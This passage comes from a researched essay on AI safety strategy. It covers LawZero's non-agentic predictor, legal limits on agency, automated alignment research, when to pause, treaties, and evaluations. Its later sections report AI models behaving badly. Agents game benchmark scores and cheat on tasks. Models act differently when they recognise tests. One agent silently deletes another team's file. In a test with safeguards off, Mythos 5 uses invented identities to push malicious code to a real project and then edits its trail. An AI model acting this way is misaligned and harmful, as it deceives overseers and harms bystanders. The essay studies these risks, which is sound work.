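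Bengio and colleagues point out that the tiny figure assumes the errors are independent, an assumption the theorem doesn't make. One mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors together. If 1% of Predictors had that belief built in, R would be at least 1%. They propose searching for dangerous Predictors among many with similar training error. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

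### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published more theory than test results. The safety case sets out what the software that separates facts from claims must do, but it includes no finished algorithm and leaves experiments on the main assumptions to future work.

In an experiment published by LawZero, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models at one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One kind of disturbance imitated dropout, a technique developers have used in training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained. A model that could do this might behave well only during training. That is a reason to want an alternative to ordinary models, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI works.

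The organisation is small compared with the companies whose models it hopes to make safe. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July that it had about 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year. Its immediate aim was a guardrail for existing models, and it hadn't decided what its final product would be. On 16 September, Canada and Germany announced funding of up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). That is less than a third of the $1 billion Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending in one year on training environments alone.

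In an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that training an honest AI requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that critics think Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because the best models are improving fast and are expensive to match. The delay would also be a problem for the guardrail, because a Predictor that understands computer security less well than the agent it is checking may not recognise an attack.

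### Whether a planner is already an agent

Yudkowsky objects that an AI that only writes plans effectively becomes an agent once somebody acts on them. In his example, a malfunctioning time machine has no goals, but following its output could kill people. The strength of the objection depends on how the system arrives at its output.

Farmers bring in hay and airlines cancel flights because of weather forecasts. This doesn't make the forecasting system an agent, because it doesn't choose its forecasts for their effect on farmers or airlines, and would produce the same forecasts if nobody read them.

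An AI trained only to forecast can still learn to influence events if its forecasts affect the outcomes. Suppose an AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and its training penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. Suppose also that depositors react to the forecasts, so that a run follows a 95% forecast 95% of the time, a 50% forecast half the time, and a 5% forecast 5% of the time. All three forecasts are accurate, but the average penalty for a forecast of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.0475 for the other two. An AI trained on outcomes that occur after its forecasts are published would therefore learn to make extreme forecasts, and could ruin a bank because doing so reduced its penalty.

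Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive because the penalty never depends on what a published forecast caused. If several forecasts would each come true once published, the software around the Predictor chooses among them by an explicit rule, such as picking the one least likely to cause harm.

A theorem prover plans in the sense that it searches for steps that lead to a goal. But the steps are inferences, and acting on a proof mostly means checking it, which doesn't require trusting the prover. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore weak against a program that only searches for proofs. The best AI mathematicians of 2026 do more than that. Claude, for example, acted as an agent when it coordinated copies of itself to work on the Riemann hypothesis, even though the mathematics it produced was harmless.

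Suppose software gives a predictor the goal of keeping a company's website online and has it rate 1,000 possible actions by how likely they are to achieve that goal. The software carries out the highest-rated action, reports the result to the predictor and repeats the process. Together, the predictor and the software are an agent, as Bengio and colleagues accepted in 2025. Yudkowsky's objection succeeds here because this agent can be dangerous even if the predictor has no hidden goal. If the surest way to keep the website online is to lock out the administrators who could switch it off, an honest predictor will rate that action highest.

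Bengio and colleagues reply that a system may have agency as long as that agency is visible. They would put the goal in software that people can inspect, or leave it with people themselves, and keep the Predictor honest and free of goals. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The scaffold holds the goal and makes the plan, and the Predictor forecasts what the patch would do. An engineer can read the goal in such a system, whereas the goals of an agent trained by reward are spread through billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. The Predictor may use tools to answer a question more accurately, but developers must not train it on the effects of its tool use in the world.

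This reply deals better with hidden goals than with the search for effective plans. If 100 of the 1,000 actions are seriously harmful and the guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions, one gets through on average. If harmful actions tend to be the most effective, because they ignore limits that the others respect, the software may well choose that one. A planner that considered a million actions would find many more of the guardrail's mistakes.

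Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand this sort of pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They add that their own definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. That argument is reasonable for a system that answers questions, but less so for one in which a powerful planner keeps proposing actions until the guardrail allows one. They leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor to later work, although Yudkowsky's objection is mainly about such agents.

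### The economic pull towards agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that competition would favour agents even if safer systems were possible. A "tool AI" gives people information and leaves the decisions to them, which slows the work. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each of which takes the AI ten seconds to do and a person five minutes to review. An agent would finish in about 17 minutes, while a tool AI with a human reviewer would take more than eight and a half hours.

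Branwen also argued that agents would be better at thinking. An AI that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on each part of a problem, and when to run a program or search a database. Reinforcement learning can improve all of these choices. If this is right, a developer who gives up agency also gives up some intelligence, and a non-agentic AI might never become useful enough at the hardest work for the window to begin.

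AI companies have behaved much as Branwen predicted. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025, and Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code the following month. By 2026 companies were spending heavily on environments for training agents. Mathematics is a good test of the claim about thinking because it requires little contact with the world. Even in mathematics, Claude made its progress on the Riemann hypothesis by deciding what to try, read and check.

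These events show what companies chose to build, not necessarily what works best. Nobody has spent comparable sums on a non-agentic system, so the limits of such systems are unknown.

LawZero is already researching agentic versions of the design, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), and Wiblin writes that Bengio believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Bengio and colleagues also address the worry about competition by letting the system as a whole search for information and use tools. If a guardrail checked each action in two seconds, the 100-step job would take 20 minutes, which would remove most of the delay caused by supervision. But a guardrail is a countermeasure that would keep the window open by making agents harder to misuse or lose control of, rather than by keeping AI non-agentic.

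Misbehaving agents could weaken the commercial case for agentic AI. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio described recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and worked together towards goals nobody had set, such as launching cyberattacks. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. Companies therefore have some reason to buy guardrails, or to use less autonomous systems for sensitive work. The same pressure gives less protection against an AI takeover. Nobody could sue a company after such a disaster, so companies have less financial reason to prepare for one than for a data leak.

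Even if one company built only non-agentic AI, a rival's agent could still cause a loss of control that affects everyone. Some researchers have therefore proposed legal limits on how agentic AI can be.

### Limiting agency by law

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposed such limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is most concerned about AI that combines a high degree of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess engine is extremely intelligent but can only play chess. A self-driving car is autonomous but only drives. A chatbot may be intelligent and know something about every subject, but it waits for people to ask it questions. An AI would probably need all three to take control from humans.

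Aguirre would set stricter rules for systems that combined more of these properties. Developers of systems strong in all three would face strict liability and pay for any harm the system caused, even if they had been careful. Systems that clearly lacked one of the properties would be exempt from the harshest rules, which would give companies a reason to build powerful tools that were narrow or passive. He would also cap the computing power used to train and run AI, a measure that belongs with proposals to slow development altogether.

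Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to regulate, because a scaffold can add it after a model's release. A customer could have a chatbot running in a loop within hours of a regulator approving it. The agency overhang creates the same problem. The rules would have to cover the assembled system and whoever assembled it, as well as the company that trained the model. They would have been easier to introduce in early 2025, because leading products now combine all three properties to some extent, and restricting them would take away something many businesses use.

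*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and adjusting agency inside the model. It divides agency into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it gets without asking people for guidance, and goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues a goal after a setback.

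They would train probes, which are simple statistical detectors, to recognise each dimension in the model's internal activity. An "agency slider" would then change that activity while the model was running:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers representing the model's internal state at one layer, v is the direction in which those numbers move as a trait such as persistence increases, and α is how far to push them. Another probe measures the result, and software adjusts α until the measurement reaches the chosen level. A system that managed a power grid could have high persistence and low independence, so that it kept working on a fault but asked before doing anything unusual.

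Regulators could use the same scale to require tests before release, to set stricter limits on agency in risky fields and to ban any system above a certain level. Insurers could charge more to cover agents with more agency. Boddy and Joseph expect a deceptive model to have more trouble hiding its internal activity than disguising its answers.

They haven't yet shown that the sliders work. Earlier researchers built similar controls for a chatbot's representation of its user, such as the user's age or education, but a tendency to pursue long plans may not correspond to a single direction. The scaffold is again a weak point, because software that repeats the goal at every step for a year makes the whole system persistent, however low the model's own reading. People who download a model's weights can also run it without the sliders.

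A legal ceiling on agency would also need a numerical value that depends on the AI's skill. In the example with invented numbers, an agency of 7 is harmless in an AI with a skill of 4 but enough for a takeover at a skill of 8. At a skill of 12, an agency of 3 would be enough. Regulators would therefore have to lower the ceiling every time AI became more skilled, despite requests from businesses to raise it.

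## Slowing down inside the window and using the time

Limits on agency could lengthen the window, but the extra months help only if people finish more safety work before it closes. Suppose a team does one unit of safety work a month without AI. If AI doubles the team's output and the window lasts 24 months, the team finishes 48 units. If AI multiplies the team's output by ten but the window lasts only eight months, the team finishes 80.

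Researchers disagree about how much alignment work remains. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. In contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI think alignment is probably too difficult to solve in a hurry. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a halt that could last for decades.

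### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith thinks a lot depends on which of two feedback loops runs faster. In the capabilities loop, AI speeds up the research that produces more capable AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already run safely to work out how to run more capable AI safely, then use that AI to do the same for still more capable AI.

AI in the safety loop could do alignment research, help rivals coordinate, and help forecast which systems will be dangerous. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

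Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would take 12 months to build each new generation of AI, and that another team would take just as long to do the safety work for it. If AI speeds up the building tenfold and the safety work only threefold, the new generation is ready in 1.2 months but the safety work takes four, so developers have to wait 2.8 months before they can safely use each generation. If AI doesn't speed up the safety work at all, they have to wait almost 11 months, and a company with impatient rivals may not wait that long.

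Waiting also slows the safety loop, because safety researchers go without the help that more capable AI would have provided. During a long pause, they would have only the AI that existed when the pause began.

Carlsmith sees several ways in which the safety loop could fail:

- People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad.
- An AI that wants power may sabotage safety work while doing capabilities work well.
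- AI may learn the skills that safety research requires long after it learns the skills that capabilities research requires.
- Too little time may remain once AI is useful.
- Companies may spend too little money, computing power and staff time on safety.

He offers no particular solution to the last two problems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he calls such practical problems extremely serious and writes that people will simply have to do the work and make time for it.

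Wentworth, who had criticised Carlsmith's single scale of capability, doubted these categories too. He agreed that most objections he hears fall into groups like Carlsmith's, but thought the groups might describe the current debate better than they describe future AI. Carlsmith accepted that this was a risk. Experiments with AI researchers now provide some evidence that doesn't depend on how people sort the arguments.

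### How well AI does alignment research

Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The copies had to train a strong model using answers from a weaker model that often made mistakes. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

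PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from it, and "ceiling" is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap, which is a score of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Claude reached 0.97 in five days, and its work cost about $18,000.

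The copies also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. For example, they changed a single answer, resubmitted the whole set and learned the correct answer from whether the score went up. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a much larger Claude model, using Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used stricter tests. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score from a separate program. It could then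 look at the other agents' results and try again.

The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five tests of each failure at once. On each test, a method's result was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero rather than its ordinary average of 53%. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

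For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, versus $150 for a human researcher, and they did no better when starting from a human idea.

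A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about an AI determined to sabotage safety research.

The last experiment was a small version of the safety loop. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on this kind of audit, and the audit covered only the ten known failures.

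These agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one needed only half an hour of training. If a failure appears only after an AI has worked on something for three days, an agent with 48 hours can't finish a single test of it. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities as the remaining failures get harder to observe.

People also chose what the agents should measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied AI agents that create new tests, and found that humans still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Human ideas didn't help in the August results, but those agents already had their tests, so the two findings are compatible. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) uses the same distinction to argue that safety researchers should build more tasks with a measurable score, since AI companies are using such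 tasks to automate capabilities research. People would still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes three kinds of work: running experiments, conceptual research (which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it), and the engineering work of making a particular model more aligned. AI that can automate capabilities research should also be able to run alignment experiments, since the skills are much the same. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable sign of progress to train on. If he is right, safety researchers may soon have far more experimental results than they know how to interpret.

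### Safety work that nobody can check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how AI could mislead safety researchers without trying to sabotage them. Capabilities researchers can check their work directly by training a model and seeing whether its score goes up. But alignment researchers can't put an AI in a position to take control to see whether it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about the real situation.

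Scientists in other fields can make errors of judgement and recover. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity later led them to abandon the idea. With powerful AI, people might not discover that a safety assessment was wrong until after they had released a dangerous system.

Combining evidence is difficult even if every result is correct. Suppose three tests each miss a scheming AI (one that secretly works against its developers) 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes all three fail, they all miss it at least 5% of the time. Copies of one model have the same training, so a large body of research by those copies could contain many shared errors.

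Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in AI's work than in people's. Developers train AI to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that people rarely would, such as giving a file a name that lets a model recognize it is being tested. Signs of trouble have already appeared in developers' tests with impossible programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases.

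The argument is much weaker against experiments like those in the August study, where a hidden test can expose a method that doesn't work, than against letting AI decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that a new system is safe. Carlsmith hopes people can start with research they can check and use it to learn how to trust AI with the rest. That would take time, even if AI did most of the work.

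### When people could hand over the work

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt considers when people could hand nearly everything over to AI, including building its successors, dealing with risks from other developers and deciding strategy. He would do this as soon as AI was slightly above the minimum ability required, because more capable AI is more likely to scheme and harder to supervise.

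The AI would need to avoid scheming, really try to do what people intended, and have good judgement, roughly on par with the best human safety researchers, according to Greenblatt. It would also have to let people correct it or shut it down throughout the equivalent of years or decades of human work. Greenblatt doesn't think disagreement among today's researchers rules out an AI with good enough judgement. He thinks the judgement of any one of several thoughtful people who disagree would probably be enough, though the AI might work less efficiently, perhaps five times more slowly.

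Even an imperfect first AI could be good enough to make its successors more trustworthy than itself, and they would then do the same for theirs. If it wasn't good enough, its faults could get worse with each generation. Greenblatt is fairly confident that this threshold exists, but not about where it is.

AI would need some lead over rival developers, because keeping each generation trustworthy takes work that a careless rival could skip. Greenblatt guesses that, after a good start, AI would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month.

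Preparing for the handover is likely to take people longer. Suppose the preparation takes four months, and AI then has to do work that would take people two years. If AI works 20 times as fast as people, the whole process takes 5.2 months. If it works 500 times as fast, it still takes just over four months. Waiting for a faster and more dangerous AI would therefore save little time.

Researchers would have to test whether the AI is fit for work whose results they can't check, and the tests would be smaller in scale than the real handover. Greenblatt expects the testing to be a mess if they have only a few months, and much easier if slow progress or a coordinated pause gives them a few years. He worries that companies will keep building more powerful AI and put off preparing for the handover.

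His plan might also fail if the handover requires AI to learn from few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. It may require this because some strategic questions come with very little evidence. An AI that learned so efficiently could also study far more material than any person, and might quickly become vastly superhuman. The window might then close before people have an AI they can trust with the work. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that the handover won't require this ability.

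### When to spend a pause

If people will accept only a limited pause, Carlsmith sees a case for taking it inside the window. Suppose they will accept 12 months, and AI makes safety researchers 1.5 times as productive before the window opens and five times as productive inside it. A pause before the window would then produce as much work as 18 months without AI, and a pause inside it would produce as much as 60. After the window closes, people would be pausing with AI that could already take control.

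But an early pause may make later ones easier. Governments would get practice at negotiating, inspectors would set up their systems, and slowing down would start to seem like a normal policy. Suppose people spend three of the 12 months early. They get 4.5 units from those months and 45 from the other nine, for a total of 49.5, which is 10.5 fewer than if they had waited. The early pause is still worth it if the experience makes people willing to extend the later one by a little over two months.

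There are also good reasons to distrust a developer who races ahead and promises to pause at the last moment. By then the company may have investors who expect the next model and rivals close behind. In the example, waiting to pause produces more work on average if the later pause has a better than 30% chance of happening. That is far too low a standard, because if the pause never happens, the window also closes.

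The developer would also have to recognise the last safe moment. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping early because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. If people stop too late, banning the training of new models won't be enough, because they will also have to control how everyone uses the dangerous models that already exist.

Pausing early and pausing inside the window differ less now than they did when Carlsmith wrote about the choice in 2025. AI can already do useful alignment research when software can score the results, so researchers would have AI help during a pause that began now. But such a pause might still come too early for AI to help much with conceptual research.

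### When safety costs the most

The investment in safety needed to keep the risk acceptable is also likely to change as AI improves. Cotton-Barratt calls this investment the "safety tax" and expects it to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

An AI only about as capable as people would struggle to gain enough power to threaten humanity, and a company could watch for one trying to gain influence within it. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems may have worked out much of the theory of how to make it safe. The period in between is more dangerous, partly because AI is then most likely to be far better at capabilities research than at safety research.

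One reader questioned whether the cost would fall again. Some of the work requires good judgement about philosophical questions, which have no agreed answers to train on. The reader gave only a 30% or 40% chance that, without a special effort by developers, superintelligence would be good enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophe.

A high tax would be hard for one company to bear. Greenblatt considers the possibility that safety takes ten times as much effort as capabilities. A company with 1,000 AI workers would then have about 91 working on capabilities, while a rival of the same size that ignored safety would have all 1,000, or 11 times as many.

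If Cotton-Barratt is right, the costs may be highest around when the window closes or soon after. People who used up their willingness to pause inside the window would have none left for that period, but their work during the pause could lower those costs. He recommends preparing for the peak by laying the political groundwork and speeding up the uses of AI that would help.

### Whether anyone would agree to slow down

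In 2021, Ngo compared possible measures to restrain AI with large past efforts to estimate how hard the measures would be. His scale ran from the bans on chemical and biological weapons up to the Second World War, with climate change and the Apollo programme in between. He guessed that a ban on AI above a certain level of autonomy, enforced by the United States and China, would take about as much effort as the fight against climate change. He called these guesses "wild speculations".

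Yudkowsky thought that only an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to gain significant time, and that the world would not come close to making one. He especially criticized Ngo's suggestion that the United States and China could stop every other country from becoming a leader in AI with about as much effort as it took to ban chemical weapons. People hated chemical weapons and few companies profited from them, whereas AI is profitable and many American allies would want it. Yudkowsky expected enforcing such a ban to require military threats against those allies.

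Shulman agreed that AI would be much harder to ban than chemical weapons, and added that the Soviet Union had secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after agreeing to a ban. But he pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, in which one Dutch company, ASML, makes the necessary machines. He guessed that if the world lost this capacity, rebuilding it would take between two and ten years. Yudkowsky found this plausible and slightly lowered his estimate of the effort needed to control chips, to perhaps that of the First World War, at least until other countries built their own supply chain.

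Ngo expected governments to put about as much effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID, and thought an effort on the scale of climate change was possible but unlikely. By his estimates, a ban on autonomous AI would probably not happen. He concluded that he had been too optimistic about governance at the start of the debate.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes advantage of the concentration of chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor smaller runs above 10^22. The ban is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted number of operations to train. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

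Limits on computing power would weaken over time, because the number of operations needed to train AI to a given level falls about threefold a year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years. A developer could then train an AI as capable as today's 10^24 limit allows, using a run too small for inspectors to monitor. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this ban is controversial, but think inspectors could enforce it because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

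The length of a pause would depend on who joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. At the earlier rate of five units of safety work a month, the first pause would allow time for about 30 units and the second about 120.

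They meant the treaty to take effect before AI could automate AI research. If it took effect later, they write, inspectors would have to control how people use existing AI as well as how they train new models, because existing AI could find more efficient training methods. METR's finding that AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic suggests that this harder task is already close.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty, and propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is at most an early step of this kind. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared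 warnings about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but the United States and China did not, and both Ngo's ban and the draft treaty depend on those two countries.

Companies that try to slow down together also face a legal risk. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

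Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but wanted regulators to issue guidance. Guidance might reduce the legal risk of sharing test results, but an agreement to delay new models would restrict competition much more directly. A law that required every company to slow down would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

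## Signs that the window is closing

Slowing down inside the window works only if people can tell roughly where in it they are, which requires knowing what AI systems can do and how well the safeguards hold. People also study what AI systems are inclined to do, but good behaviour can't show that the window is open, because the window closes once AI is able to take over, even if it never would.

A model's inclinations still matter, because they determine how dangerous life would be after the window closed. They also affect the other evidence, since a model inclined to hide its abilities would make the window look longer than it is.

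### What AI systems can do

A test can't measure a model's ability beyond the level of its hardest tasks. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on its abilities. METR (2026) couldn't find a limit. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and setting a limit would have required more hard tasks than METR had ready.

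METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR also relied on a little extra information from Anthropic. This evidence is a reasonable basis for a judgement, but it is much less exact than a score.

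Anthropic ran into the same difficulty. Its best tests of whether AI can automate research have "saturated", meaning that models now score too high for the results to be informative, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, almost four months after that date. Such a threshold is of little use if evaluators with access to private data can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

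A conclusion can also be right when the evidence offered for it is poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. For example, nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. If a model could take control, evidence that appears only after its release would come too late to serve as a warning.

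Test scores can overstate or understate a model's abilities. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents can use their tools to cheat on tests, and built a program to search its old transcripts for cheating. A score may be too low because the scaffold is poor, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games, or because the model is holding back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but lists that possibility as a limitation of its case.

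### What AI systems are inclined to do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers a model's inclinations much harder to test than its abilities. A tester can ask a model to break into a practice server and see whether it succeeds. To learn whether the model would break into a server without being told to, the tester has to create an opportunity that the model treats as real. AISI says these tests are still at an early stage.

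A model may behave better in tests because it recognises them. For example, a model might misbehave in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers see it misbehave 1.9% of the time. If its successor recognises 99% and is otherwise identical, they see 1.1%. Measured misbehaviour has fallen by more than 40% without any change in real-world behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

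Training can have a similar effect even if the model doesn't recognise the test. If a developer trains a model on situations much like those in a test, the model may learn how to behave in those situations and little else. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game tests of alignment. She adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control.

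Cheating is one of the easier kinds of misconduct to count. In July 2026, AISI reported on five leading models that had to find a hidden piece of data within set limits. It counted as cheating any shortcut that the rules banned or that went outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in 475 runs per model, cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

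In December the AI security startup Gray Swan published rates for 20 models doing more ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

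| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary widely between models, and even the two Gemini 4 models, released six days apart, differ by more than a factor of two. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so cheating doesn't simply increase with ability, and developers can apparently do a lot to reduce it. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% isn't directly comparable with the 12.6% that AISI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, because the tasks were different, and hard security puzzles may lead to more cheating than office work.

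It is less clear how much small-scale cheating reveals about a takeover. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a sign of worse to come when more is at stake. Anthropic research from August, cited by InternetUA, gives this some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Good behaviour on low-stakes tasks is much weaker evidence that a model will behave well when more is at stake. An AI waiting for a chance to take control would have strong reason to avoid being caught deleting somebody's files, so a rate of 0.8% is good evidence against carelessness but poor evidence against scheming.

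### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 an AI system attacked strangers during a test, although nobody had told it to. AISI had given agents a security challenge in a simulated network and run it 122 times across seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it had left the internet connected and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

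In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

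The agents were trying to finish their task. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to believe that there was no permitted solution, which may have pushed them towards forbidden ones. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents also turned to forbidden solutions in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people. AISI writes that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

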